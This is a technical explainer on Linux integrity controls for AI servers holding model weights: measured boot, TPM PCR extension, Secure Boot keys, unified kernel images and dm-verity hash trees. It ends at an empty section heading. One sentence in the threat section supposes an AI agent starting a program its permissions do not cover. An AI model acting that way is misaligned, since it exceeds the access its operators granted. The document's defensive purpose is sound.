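# Linux execution integrity on AI servers: IMA, dm-verity and measured boot

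## What the controls are for and what they are built from

Execution integrity means that a computer runs only code its owner approved, unaltered since approval. Linux, the usual operating system on the GPU servers that train and serve AI models, has several mechanisms for this, covering code from the firmware that starts the machine to individual programs. Some block code that fails a check, while others let everything run and keep a record that another machine can inspect.

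A server that answers users' requests with a company's own model may keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, encrypted on disk. The server cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the serving software decrypts them into memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that someone must decrypt and deploy before use, and that an attacker can steal by compromising the machines that do so.

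If an unapproved program runs on this server with enough privileges, it can read the decrypted weights just as the serving software does. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the server has already unlocked the disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* uses nearly the same scenario as its example of what IPE, a kernel module that restricts which files may execute, should prevent. In that example, an untrusted program is downloaded along with its own copies of the system libraries it needs.

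The server could have blocked the program from starting. Failing that, it could have kept a record of the program that the program could not erase, so that another machine would detect it.

### Who might put the program there

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. One category is running unauthorised code. Several others, such as stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and bribed staff, can easily give an attacker the means to run it.

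An outside intruder typically needs a flaw in software that the server exposes, or a password or key that someone else lost, but an insider needs neither. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts insiders in the same class of attacker as criminal syndicates, the third of five. A syndicate in that class has roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. An insider has far fewer people, less time and less money, but starts with access.

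A supplier can also unknowingly deliver the program inside a library or driver that an attacker has tampered with. Experts in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs. The study concerned the theft of research ideas rather than weights, but the finding carries over because both depend on the same open-source software. Finally, an AI agent with access to the server can start a program that its permissions do not cover, without anyone asking for it.

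The controls work better against some of these than others. They check where code came from and whether anyone has changed it, but not what it is for. An intruder's own tool fails such a check, but a malicious update that the supplier signed in the normal way passes, as does a malicious program signed by an employee who holds the signing key. The Linux kernel documentation lists malicious but authorised developers among the threats IPE cannot stop.

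### The layers of a server

Firmware is the software that manufacturers store on the motherboard and on devices such as network cards and GPUs. When the power comes on, the processor runs the motherboard's firmware first. That firmware sets up the hardware and starts a boot loader, a small program that loads the kernel.

The kernel is the core of Linux. It allocates memory and processor time, controls the hardware, and allows or denies every request by a program to open a file or start another program. Drivers, including those for GPUs, are often kernel modules, which are code that is loaded into the running kernel and has all of its privileges.

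Ordinary programs run above the kernel, each under a user account, and the kernel keeps them out of one another's memory. One account, root, belongs to the administrator and can by default read any file, stop any program and install new software. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files and list of running programs, so that from inside it looks like a separate computer. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel from one container also controls the others.

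Each layer can be trusted only if the layers under it can be trusted. An altered kernel can return false information to every program on the machine, including a program that looks for altered kernels. The checks therefore start at the lowest layer, and an attacker gains more by compromising a low layer than a high one.

Root and the kernel are easy to confuse because the difference hardly mattered for most of the history of Linux. Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years working on the kernel's defences against root, wrote on the blog mjg59 in 2020 that root is privileged, "but nevertheless a user". A program running as root cannot reach into the kernel's memory by itself, but it could get access through the kernel in many ways, for instance by loading a module or opening a special file that represents the machine's memory. This caused little concern while no widely used mechanism checked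 the kernel. Once firmware began to verify the kernel at start-up, this access became a security hole, because root could change the kernel a minute after the check and leave behind a program that repeated the change after every restart.

The separation between root and the kernel matters here because the kernel also performs the integrity checks. *Why lock down the kernel* (Garrett, 2017) lists program measurement and signature enforcement among the functions that rely on a trustworthy kernel. If root can rewrite the kernel, root can disable the check that would have stopped an unapproved program. Lockdown, a kernel mode available since Linux 5.4, blocks the usual ways of doing this. According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, a kernel in this mode accepts only modules that have a valid signature or are approved by another kernel check, and it denies root direct access to kernel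 memory.

A reader of Garrett's post asked what good an unmodified kernel does if an attacker can still replace the shell, the program through which an administrator types commands. It does little on its own, but the kernel carries out any check on the shell, so the kernel has to be protected first.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a ten-line script or a disk image. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the input gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. The function is cryptographic because nobody knows a practical way to construct an input with a chosen digest, or to find two different inputs that share one. Software can therefore check whether two files match by comparing only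 their digests.

A digital signature adds a person or organisation. The signer has a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. The signer combines the file's digest with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. If the private key is on the server itself, an intruder who becomes root may be able to sign things too, so the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* advises keeping it elsewhere. (IMA, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, is the kernel component that hashes files when programs run or read them.)

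Approving code by its digest approves only one exact version, so someone has to add a new digest at every update. Approving a signer avoids that work, but an old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification, therefore recommends recording both the signer and the digest where revocation matters, so that someone can later withdraw approval from one bad version without rejecting everything from that vendor.

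### Measuring and enforcing

Measuring code means hashing it and recording the digest. The code then runs, whatever the digest is. Enforcing means refusing to run code that fails a check. IMA can do either. According to the IMA documentation, measurement requires a safe place to keep the record and an independent machine to read it. Appraisal, IMA's blocking function, works entirely on the server and requires neither.

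Unlike enforcement, measurement blocks nothing itself, but other machines can act on the record. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes a network that issues no certificates to a server whose start-up measurements are wrong, so the server can still run any software but cannot communicate with anything important. The server's disk can also stay encrypted unless the measurements are right. A verifier, the remote service that compares the record with a policy, can also detect some problems that a signature check misses, such as a validly signed driver that the operator never chose to install or an outdated version of an approved program.

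With measurement alone, a verifier detects the unapproved program only after it has started, which may be too late to protect the decrypted weights. Enforcement blocks the program before it runs, but it also blocks a legitimate program whose signature is missing. A server can do both, and there is a good argument that it should when it handles weights, because enforcement keeps the program out and measurement gives other machines a record of what ran.

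Most of these checks, of either kind, examine code only when it loads. IMA hashes a file at first access and, according to its documentation, does not detect later changes in memory. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program and works entirely inside that program never loads a file that IMA could flag. Wisehart leaves attacks after start-up to separate monitoring software, for which the start-up checks provide a known starting point. Lockdown acts on a running system by denying requests, but it does not inspect the kernel's memory for changes already made.

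### The TPM and the extend formula

A record is of little use if an intruder can edit it, so servers usually rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to protect it. The TPM has its own memory, separate from the server's, and the server can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group's specification allows the TPM to be a separate chip or code that runs on the main processor in a protected mode. The specification's principle is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately, so the TPM does not restrict what the server does.

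The record goes into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each the size of one digest. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only extend the register, which means sending the TPM a digest and having the TPM compute

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

where H is the hash function and || means writing one value directly after the other. Apart from a reset, which for the registers that record start-up generally requires restarting the machine, there is no other way to change a PCR. After three measurements d1, d2 and d3, a register that began at zero holds H(H(H(0 || d1) || d2) || d3).

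A toy example shows the effect. Every digest has two digits, and H is the remainder after dividing by 97. The boot loader's digest is 25, the kernel's is 61 and the first program's is 08. All three go into one register, which starts at 00, although a real server spreads them over several PCRs.

- Boot loader: 00 || 25 is 0025, and the remainder is 25.
- Kernel: 25 || 61 is 2561, and the remainder is 39.
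- First program: 39 || 08 is 3908, and the remainder is 28.

An untouched machine should end at 28. If someone alters the kernel and its digest becomes 62, the register goes from 25 to 40 and ends at 31. If the three original digests arrive with the last two swapped, the register goes from 25 to 83 and ends at 19. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

The toy example also shows why H has to be a cryptographic hash. When the register holds 40, the altered kernel is already running and controls what is sent next. If it sends 05 instead of 08, the result is 4005, the remainder is 28, and the register looks clean again. Simple arithmetic is enough to find that 05, but finding the equivalent with SHA-256 would take on the order of 2^256 attempts, which is infeasible. Although the altered kernel can still add entries, it cannot erase the one that the boot loader made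 before starting it. This is why each stage must measure the next one before handing over control.

A verifier cannot work out what ran from a single number, so the server also keeps an event log that lists the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection because the verifier repeats the calculation from its entries and compares the result with the PCR, whose value the TPM signs in a report called a quote. If the intruder changes 62 back to 61 in the log, the calculation gives 28, but the PCR holds 31.

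The TPM hashes the digests that software sends it without assessing the code they represent, and it has no record of a program that was never measured. No code runs earlier to measure the first code that runs after power-on, so its correct behaviour has to be assumed. The Trusted Computing Group calls such components roots of trust and defines them as those whose misbehaviour nobody can detect.

The table shows the different ways the Linux mechanisms combine these parts. EVM (the Extended Verification Module) protects the file metadata that IMA relies on. dm-verity and fs-verity check stored data against a tree of hashes.

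| Mechanism | What it checks | When | Records or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | Signatures on the boot loader and kernel | At start-up, before each runs | Blocks |
| Measured boot | Firmware, boot loader, kernel and their settings | At start-up, before each runs | Records |
| dm-verity | Every block of a read-only disk image | As the kernel reads the block from disk | Blocks |
| fs-verity | The contents of a single file | As the kernel reads the file from disk | Blocks |
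| IMA measurement | Files that the policy selects | When a program first runs or reads them | Records |
| IMA appraisal | The hash or signature of those files | Before a program runs or reads them | Blocks |
| EVM | File metadata, such as owner and permissions | Together with IMA appraisal | Blocks |
| IPE | Whether a file comes from a verified source | Before the file executes | Blocks |
| Lockdown | Root's requests to alter the running kernel | At each request | Blocks |
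| Remote attestation | PCR values and event logs | When a verifier asks | Neither; the verifier decides what follows |

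## Measured boot: recording what starts before and with the kernel

In measured boot, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one and extends a PCR with the digest before running it. Most servers now start through UEFI, a standard for motherboard firmware and the programs it launches. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) defines what UEFI firmware must hash and which PCR each digest goes into. Server firmware generally follows it too, although the title refers to PC clients. The specification assigns PCRs 0 to 7 to the firmware and 8 to 15 to the operating system. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists what Linux software puts in those.

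### One start-up, from power-on to the kernel

On a server with an ordinary Linux distribution, a small piece of the motherboard's firmware runs first and starts the rest. The rest then runs the option ROMs, which are drivers stored on add-in cards such as network adapters and GPUs, and starts shim, a small loader that exists because of Secure Boot.

Shim starts GRUB, the main boot loader. GRUB reads a configuration file and loads the kernel and the initial file system, or initrd. The initrd is a small set of programs and drivers that run from memory to find and unlock the main disk. GRUB also passes the kernel its command line, a line of text that sets the kernel's options.

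| Step | Data hashed | Hashed by | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firmware code | Its version, sometimes its contents | Itself, or the processor | 0 |
| Rest of the motherboard firmware | Code and built-in drivers | First firmware code, then the firmware | 0 |
| Firmware settings | Boot order, processor microcode updates, some hardware data | Firmware | 1 |
| Secure Boot settings | Whether it is on, and its key lists | Firmware | 7 |
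| Option ROMs | Driver code; driver settings | Firmware | 2; 3 |
| Shim | The shim file; the disk's partition table | Firmware | 4; 5 |
| GRUB | The GRUB file | Shim | 4 |
| Keys that shim accepts | Shim's certificates and revocation data; keys added by the machine's owner | Shim | 7; 14 |
| GRUB's instructions | Every command, and the kernel command line | GRUB | 8 |
| Kernel and initrd | Every file GRUB reads, including its configuration | GRUB | 9 |
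| Files used after start-up | Files that IMA's policy selects, after a first entry that summarises PCRs 0 to 9 | Kernel | 10 |

The first code to run is the weakest point in the sequence. The specification lets it measure itself, which proves little because an altered version could report the original's digest. On some machines, the processor hashes this code before running it. PCR 0 then starts at 4 instead of 0, and the event log records that starting value so a verifier can begin its calculation there.

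PCR 0 covers code that the motherboard's manufacturer supplies, while PCR 2 covers code on cards that the owner can add or swap. An operator can therefore require one approved value for PCR 0 and apply a looser policy to PCR 2. A card's option ROM runs on the server's main processor, but a GPU also has firmware that runs on the GPU. The specification recommends but does not require measuring that firmware, and only on cards that support a protocol for reporting it. If software updates a card's firmware while the server is running, PCR 2 stays out of date until the next restart.

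Before the firmware starts anything from a disk, it extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a fixed value called a separator, even when the owner has disabled the TPM. Without the separator, firmware that skipped its measurements would leave the registers at zero, and later code could extend them with the digests of a clean machine. Some firmware omits the separator, so systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, can extend most of these registers with its own separator when the operating system first gets access to the TPM.

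A server may try several disks before one boots, and the firmware records each program it runs in PCR 4. The Trusted Computing Group warns verifiers not to ignore entries from failed attempts, because malicious code that ran first could add entries that make it look as though it had failed and the firmware had moved on. A boot loader that measures nothing leaves no record of what it loads, but PCR 4 still shows that the loader ran.

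None of these steps repeats when Linux starts a new kernel directly from the running one (kexec), and the PCRs keep their old values.

### Secure Boot and its keys

Measured boot would only record a malicious program that somebody put in GRUB's place, but Secure Boot would refuse to run it. The firmware decides using four sets of keys and hashes:

- The platform key (PK) usually belongs to the manufacturer and authorises changes to the key exchange keys.
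- The key exchange keys (KEK) authorise changes to the two lists below.
- The allow list (db) holds certificates and hashes of code that the firmware accepts.
- The deny list (dbx) holds certificates and hashes that the firmware rejects even if the allow list covers them.

Nearly every x86 computer comes with Microsoft's certificates in these lists, according to *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (Steve, 2026), by a developer who works on Secure Boot for Debian. Without shim, Linux distributors would have to ask Microsoft to sign every new kernel. According to Red Hat, Microsoft signs a distributor's shim once it has passed a public security review. The shim contains the distributor's own certificate and uses it to check GRUB and the kernel, so the distributor can sign these without going back to Microsoft.

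Administrators who build their own kernels or drivers can add a machine-owner key (MOK). Root can request this from the running system, but according to the IMA documentation, somebody must then confirm it in a menu at the next restart. This stops an intruder who has only root access, although on most servers anyone with access to the remote management console can reach the menu. On some distributions the kernel also accepts modules signed with a MOK, so an added key can affect which modules load long after start-up. A verifier can detect an added key from PCR 14.

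### A signed loader with a known hole

In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB that let an attacker run unsigned code during start-up. Vulnerable copies of GRUB had valid signatures and still do. BlackLotus, malware for Windows, also used a vulnerable loader with a genuine Microsoft signature. The security company Eclypsium says both attacks led to new entries in the deny list. Shim can also revoke old programs through SBAT, which gives each boot program a generation number. Shim blocks any program whose number is below a set minimum.

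Both methods work only after the update reaches the server. Until then, an intruder with root can replace the current GRUB with an old one, and Secure Boot will accept it. But shim hashes the old GRUB into PCR 4 before starting it. This digest differs from the one the operator approved, and later code cannot erase it.

PCR 7 may not change, even though it is the register for Secure Boot. It records which certificate approved a program, and the distributor signed both copies of GRUB with the same one. Checking only PCR 7 therefore establishes that Secure Boot was on and whose signatures it accepted, but doesn't detect the old GRUB. To detect it, an operator has to check PCR 4 as well and accept that PCR 4 changes at every boot loader update.

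Secure Boot also has a gap that an attacker can exploit without a vulnerable loader. The server usually generates its own initrd whenever the administrator installs a kernel, so the distributor can't sign it. Nobody signs the command line either. For example, someone with root can add a password-stealing program to the initrd to copy the disk password, and every signature check will still pass. GRUB measures both the initrd and the command line, but the initrd may differ slightly between servers, in which case the operator has no single approved digest to compare it with.

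### Unified kernel images

A unified kernel image (UKI) closes this gap by putting the kernel, the initrd and the command line into one file with one signature. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Image* defines the format. The file starts with a stub, a small program that the firmware or a boot loader can run directly. The stub unpacks the other parts and starts the kernel. Only the kernel is mandatory, and the distributor or operator can add the rest. Because the signature covers the whole file, replacing the initrd inside it invalidates the signature.

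The firmware hashes the whole file into PCR 4. The stub then measures each part into PCR 11 in an order that the specification fixes, extending the register first with the digest of the part's name and then with the digest of its contents. This second set of measurements is useful because PCR 4 also reflects the boot loader and any failed boot attempts, which differ between machines. At this point PCR 11 depends only on the image, so whoever builds the image can calculate its value in advance.

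The format allows for variation in fleets where one file for every server is too rigid. An image can contain several profiles with different command lines, and the stub measures only the profile in use. Separate signed add-on files can supply extra options or an additional initrd. If the image has no built-in command line, the stub can accept one from outside, which it measures into PCR 12. The signature doesn't cover that command line, so an operator who allows this must also check PCR 12.

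### Replaying an event log

Linux exposes the firmware's event log as a file. Each entry has a PCR number, an event type, a digest and usually a description. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows an Ubuntu machine's log, which begins with three informational entries. These do not extend any PCR, so a verifier must skip them when it recalculates the PCR values.

The previous section's toy hash, the remainder after dividing by 97, is enough to show the method. Suppose the firmware directly starts a UKI that has no built-in command line, and passes it this one:

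`root=/dev/vda2 lockdown=confidentiality`

Lockdown has two levels. `integrity` stops root from altering the running kernel, and `confidentiality` also stops root from reading secrets out of it. The table shows the entries for PCRs 11 and 12, both of which start at 00. It leaves out the markers that systemd adds to PCR 11 as start-up proceeds.

| PCR | Event | Digest | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
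| 11 | Name of the kernel part | 14 | 0014 mod 97 | 14 |
| 11 | Kernel | 61 | 1461 mod 97 | 06 |
| 11 | Name of the initrd part | 37 | 0637 mod 97 | 55 |
| 11 | Initrd | 82 | 5582 mod 97 | 53 |
| 12 | Kernel command line | 45 | 0045 mod 97 | 45 |
| 12 | systemd's separator | 29 | 4529 mod 97 | 67 |

The last entry comes from a second log, which systemd keeps once the operating system is running, so the verifier needs both logs. If the TPM reports 53 and 67, the logs are consistent with the registers.

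Now suppose someone changes `confidentiality` to `integrity`. Secure Boot still accepts the image because the file is the same. PCR 11 still ends at 53 because the kernel and initrd haven't changed. But the new command line has a different digest, say 90, so PCR 12 goes from 00 to 90 and then to 08 (9029 mod 97) instead of 67.

If nobody alters the log, the verifier also calculates 08, which shows that the log is genuine. The verifier still rejects the server because this command line is not approved. If an intruder writes the old digest, 45, back into the log, the attempt fails as in the earlier example, because the result no longer matches the value in the TPM.

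The intruder could also leave the digest at 90 and edit only the description, so the log shows the old command line next to the new digest. The calculation uses only digests, so it still gives 08 and matches the TPM. To catch this, the verifier has to hash the displayed text, which gives 45, and it needs to know exactly which bytes were originally hashed. systemd's documentation specifies UTF-16 text without a terminating zero for the command line, but ASCII text with a terminating zero for the names of a UKI's parts. The Trusted Computing Group calls the event log "valuable but untrusted" and defines an optional extra hash of the whole log, stored in the TPM, that reveals edits to descriptions.

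### Predicting and signing PCR values

A verifier with the log can check each entry separately, but a TPM that releases a disk key only for certain PCR values has no log and compares only the final values. If an administrator ties the key to today's PCR 11 value and then installs a new kernel, the server can't unlock its disk at the next restart unless someone has authorized the new value in advance.

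One solution is to sign the expected values. The systemd-measure tool calculates PCR 11 for an image before it is first started, and signs the result with the builder's private key. The signature goes into the one part of the image that the stub doesn't measure, because a signature on the result can't also be an input to it, according to systemd's documentation of the stub. The administrator ties the disk key to the builder's public key instead of to a particular PCR value. After an update, the new image contains its own signed value, so the server starts normally.

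PCR 11 also changes during start-up, because systemd extends it with a short marker at each phase. By default, systemd's tool calculates a value for each of four phases, from entering the initrd to the system being ready for use. A builder can use a second key to sign only the first value. The TPM then releases a disk key tied to that second key only while the system is in the initrd, so no program can get it from the TPM later, even as root.

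The signed value for an old kernel remains valid, so an intruder who boots that kernel can still get the disk key unless the policy excludes it some other way.

The other solution is to predict the values on the server itself, which can also cover the firmware's registers. systemd-pcrlock reads the event logs from the current start-up, checks them against the PCRs, and matches the entries to a list of known components, which can include several versions of each. With two approved boot loaders and two approved kernels, for instance, the tool works out the values for all four combinations and stores in the TPM a policy that accepts any of them. According to systemd's manual page, the tool makes no prediction for a register if the log doesn't match or contains an entry it can't identify. This avoids a policy that would lock the owner out, but leaves the register unchecked.

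Because the server writes its own policy, this method puts a lot of trust in root. An intruder who becomes root on a server that started correctly can probably add a component to the approved list and have it accepted at the next restart. With signed values, that intruder would also need the builder's private key, which should be on another machine. For servers that hold weights, signing is the better choice wherever PCR 11 is sufficient. openSUSE has a similar tool, documented in *PCR-ORACLE(8)*, that supports both fixed and signed policies. The systemd project still labels both of its tools experimental.

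### Why PCR values are brittle

Because a PCR value depends on every measurement, it also changes for reasons unrelated to security. Replacing memory or a processor can change PCR 1, and repartitioning a disk changes PCR 5. Moving a network card to another slot may change PCR 2, because the firmware may measure the same option ROMs in a different order. Under an older version of the Trusted Computing Group's rules, leaving an unbootable disc in the drive changed PCR 4.

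The specification excludes values that change by themselves, such as clocks, but according to systemd's manual page, the firmware on some machines measures processor voltages and temperatures. On these machines, PCRs 1 and 3 may differ at every restart, which makes them useless for a fixed policy. Other firmware leaves out hardware data that it should measure, so systemd measures some of the missing data itself.

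Firmware updates are the most common serious case because they change PCR 0, which most policies are meant to hold constant. Wisehart notes that new firmware breaks attestation and recommends policies that the holder of a trusted key can update. On a server that uses systemd-pcrlock, the administrator should remove the firmware from the policy before the update, restart, and then add the new version. During that restart, the TPM will release the disk key whatever firmware is running, if the other registers match. An operator with thousands of servers must either accept this on every machine or obtain the new digests in advance from the manufacturer or a test machine.

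Checking log entries instead of final PCR values means maintaining fewer approved values. If a fleet has three versions of shim and four of GRUB, PCR 4 can end at twelve different values even when everything else is identical, but a verifier that reads the log needs only seven approved digests. It can also identify which component changed, whereas a wrong final value shows only that something did.

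### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and had fifteen-year lifetimes. According to Lukoshko (2026), the lead architect of the AlmaLinux distribution, the key exchange certificate expired on 24 June 2026 and the certificate used to sign shim expired on 27 June. A third certificate, for Windows itself, expired on 19 October. LWN, a Linux news site, reported in 2025 that some machines might need a firmware update to receive the replacement certificates, and that their manufacturers might not provide one.

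Servers kept booting. UEFI firmware isn't supposed to enforce the expiry dates on these certificates, so a shim that Microsoft signed before the deadline still works. On the day the shim certificate expired, *It's dead, Jim!* (Steve, 2026) reported no visible disruption.

The difficulty was getting new versions of shim signed. Microsoft created replacement certificates in 2023 but, according to Steve, only began signing shim with the new one in October 2025. Some new machines already shipped with only the 2023 certificates and rejected every older shim, while older machines without an update would reject a shim that had only the new signature. Distributors solved this by attaching both signatures to one file. The volunteers who review shim accepted 21 submissions between May and the deadline, and Red Hat released its version on 10 June, according to Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes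 in 2026*. The solution is temporary because, according to the Debian wiki, the next shim can carry only the new signature, so a machine that still lacks the 2023 certificate won't be able to start that shim with Secure Boot on.

No PCR changed on the expiry date, because nothing on the server changed that day. The updates made to protect future start-ups did change PCRs. Adding the 2023 certificates to the firmware's lists changes PCR 7, and installing a shim with two signatures usually changes PCR 4, because it usually brings a new version of the program. If an operator had tied disk keys to PCR 7 and installed the certificates without first adjusting the policy, the servers would have been unable to unlock their disks, causing the outage that people had feared from the expiry.

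Microsoft used its 2011 certificate to sign both shim and option ROMs, but now has a separate replacement certificate for each. The operator of a GPU fleet can therefore accept the option ROMs on its cards and sign its own kernel images without accepting every shim that Microsoft has signed.

Firmware accepts changes to its deny list only if one of its key exchange keys has signed them. Eclypsium, which sells tools for finding servers that missed the update, warns that new revocations will no longer reach those with only the 2011 key. Ubuntu's *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* asks manufacturers to publish the new key signed with their platform key, because existing machines can't otherwise install it. A server whose manufacturer never does this will start normally for years while still trusting a shim that other servers have revoked, and only the shim's measurement in PCR 4 would reveal it.

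## dm-verity and fs-verity: checking storage block by block

Secure Boot and measured boot cover the files that start the kernel, but a server loads nearly all its software later, from its main disk. Red Hat notes that in a default installation of its own distribution or of Debian, typically only the kernel is signed. The chain of trust does not reach the root file system, which holds the system's programs and libraries. If an intruder alters a library there, the start-up checks still pass and PCRs 0 to 9 stay the same.

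dm-verity checks each block of a read-only disk image when the kernel reads it. Hashing the whole disk before using it would delay every start and wouldn't detect a disk that returns different data an hour later.

### The hash tree

The person who builds the image runs a tool that divides it into blocks, usually 4 KiB each, and hashes each one. The tool packs the digests into hash blocks, also 4 KiB each, then hashes those, and repeats this until only one hash block remains. The digest of that last block is the root hash. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so a hash block holds 128 of them and each level of the tree is about 128 times smaller than the one below.

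A 10 GiB image has 2,621,440 data blocks and four levels of hash blocks above them. The last column lists the hash blocks that connect data block 1,000,000 to the root hash, with blocks numbered from zero.

| Level | Hash blocks | Data that one hash block covers | Hash block for data block 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20,480 | 512 KiB | 7,812 |
| Second | 160 | 64 MiB | 61 |
| Third | 2 | Up to 8 GiB | 0 |
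| Top | 1 | The whole image | 0 |

The tree has 20,643 blocks in total, which is about 81 MiB, or 0.8% of the image.

The tree can be on the same disk as the data and needs no separate protection. If an intruder changes a data block, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the lowest level of the tree. The intruder can replace that digest too, but this changes the hash block that contains it, which causes a mismatch one level up, and so on up to the root hash. Only the 32-byte root hash has to come from somewhere the intruder cannot change. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns that nothing beyond the root hash authenticates the data.

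### One read

Suppose a program needs data block 1,000,000 and the kernel has nothing from this image in memory. dm-verity reads the block from the disk and hashes it. The expected digest is in hash block 7,812, which could also be wrong. dm-verity therefore hashes that block and the three above it, for a total of five hashes to check 4 KiB of data, and compares the last result with the root hash.

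The next read requires much less hashing because dm-verity keeps verified hash blocks in memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, both features check hashes up the tree only until they reach a hash block they have already verified. Verifying each of the next 63 data blocks therefore takes one hash computation. Block 1,000,064 takes two because its digest is in hash block 7,813, which hasn't been verified yet. Random reads are slower because they more often need a lowest-level hash block that isn't in memory. The three upper levels of this tree total only 652 KiB, so they will probably stay in memory.

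If the digests match, the kernel puts the data in the page cache, its in-memory copy of file contents, and programs run from there. Later reads come from the page cache without another check. If the kernel discards the data to free memory, it has to fetch the block from storage and check it again on the next read.

If the digests differ, dm-verity by default returns an error instead of the data. A program reading the file has to handle the error, while one executing code from the block normally crashes. Microsoft demonstrates this by changing "CoCo" to "DoCo" in a small test file on the raw disk image. Any attempt to read the file then fails, and the kernel logs the errors. The rest of the image stays usable. An altered file can therefore go unnoticed for months if nobody opens it, though it has no effect during that time.

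### Where the root hash comes from

dm-verity checks only that the disk matches the root hash it was given. An intruder with root can build a different image, calculate its root hash with the standard tool and mount it, and every block will pass. What dm-verity protects against therefore depends on who can supply the hash.

For the root file system, the builder can put the hash on the kernel command line or in the initrd. Microsoft's *Towards better Code Integrity on Linux* describes a design for container servers that puts the root hash in the initrd of a signed unified kernel image. The builder has to finish the disk image before the kernel image, because the kernel image contains the disk image's root hash. A verifier can then check the whole operating system against one approved value of PCR 11, because PCR 11 reflects the root hash, which depends on every byte of the disk image.

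An ordinary GRUB installation offers much less protection because its kernel command line is unsigned. The root user can replace the root hash there with that of an altered image, and only a verifier that checks PCR 8 will detect the substitution.

The kernel can check a signature on a dm-verity root hash. Khurana, who added this feature, says one use is for images mounted after start-up, whose hashes the builder of the kernel image may not know in advance. The program that sets up the dm-verity device passes the kernel the signature along with the root hash, and the kernel refuses to create the device if the signature is invalid or comes from a key it doesn't trust.

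When checking dm-verity signatures, the kernel by default trusts only the keys compiled into it. A build option adds a second keyring, or list of keys, that accepts new certificates while the server runs if a certificate already on the list has signed them. Brauner and Sarai's *dm-verity: add dm-verity keyring* adds another keyring, used only for keys that approve disk images. It is empty and sealed unless the administrator sets a kernel command-line option to leave it open at start-up. System software can then add keys and seal the keyring, and the kernel uses the keys only after it is sealed. An intruder who gains root access after that cannot add a key.

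The Yocto Project, which provides tools for building custom Linux systems, points out that the kernel accepts dm-verity devices without a signature by default. The kernel checks a signature only if it receives one, so an intruder can avoid the check by leaving the signature out. Setting `dm_verity.require_signatures=1` on the kernel command line prevents this, as long as the intruder can't change the command line.

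Even with this setting, root can still mount an old, vulnerable image whose signature is valid, as with old copies of GRUB. Root can also run a program from an ordinary writable disk, because dm-verity doesn't control where programs run from. Blocking programs on writable disks requires a separate execution rule, such as an IPE policy.

### Options that weaken or harden the check

With `check_at_most_once`, dm-verity checks each data block only the first time it is read, and keeps one bit per block to record which have passed (320 KiB for the example image). If a block later drops out of memory, the kernel rereads it from disk without checking it again. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the option therefore detects offline tampering but not changes made while the system is running. For example, a disk with malicious firmware could return the genuine block on the first read and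 an altered one later. The option is meant for devices with little memory or processing power, so there is little reason to use it on a GPU server.

Another option, `ignore_corruption`, is worse because dm-verity logs the mismatch but still returns the altered data.

An administrator can also make the server restart or halt at the first mismatch. The device-mapper developer Mike Snitzer objected to restarting, arguing that a failed disk should wait for an administrator to repair it. Tolvanen (2020), in *New mode DM-Verity error handling*, replied that restarting achieves this on some Android devices, because their boot loader detects the error and enters a recovery mode. Tolvanen agreed that restarting makes no sense on machines whose firmware doesn't do this, because the machine would presumably find the same bad block and restart again.

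Returning an error is also risky, because some programs behave badly when a read fails. A program that can't read its list of revoked keys, for instance, might carry on without it. Maxim Suhanov reported that an attacker could cause such failures by using a disk command to make chosen sectors unreadable. No digest is wrong in this case, because the disk returns no data to hash. After his report, the Linux kernel's *dm-verity* code gained separate options to restart or halt on such errors.

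In a training cluster, halting a machine because of one worn-out disk could interrupt a job that runs on many machines. Forward error correction makes this less likely. The builder stores extra data that dm-verity can use to reconstruct a limited number of damaged blocks. dm-verity checks each reconstructed block against the hash tree before using it, so the correction data can't be used to introduce altered code. It also reports how many blocks it has corrected. An unexpected rise in that number is worth investigating, although a failing disk is a more likely cause than an intruder.

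### What the checks cost

Most of the overhead comes from hashing data that isn't yet in memory. *Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing* (Biggers, 2025) changed the code to hash two data blocks at the same time, which uses the processor more fully than hashing them one after the other. This raised hashing throughput by up to 98% on x86 processors and 70% on 64-bit Arm. Biggers measured an overall gain of roughly 35% for dm-verity reads from disk, but the result varied a lot between runs. fs-verity got the same optimization in Linux 6.18.

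The 98% gain in hashing speed and the 35% gain in overall read speed suggest that hashing took about half of the reading time on x86 before the change and a little over a third after it. This rough estimate assumes that hashing and the rest of the read happen one after the other. The true share depends heavily on the disk, because hashing takes up a larger part of the total time when the disk is faster.

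Verification adds overhead when programs and containers start, and during large reads such as loading model weights if the operator also keeps those on a verified image. It adds no further overhead for a serving process whose code is already loaded in the page cache.

### fs-verity for single files

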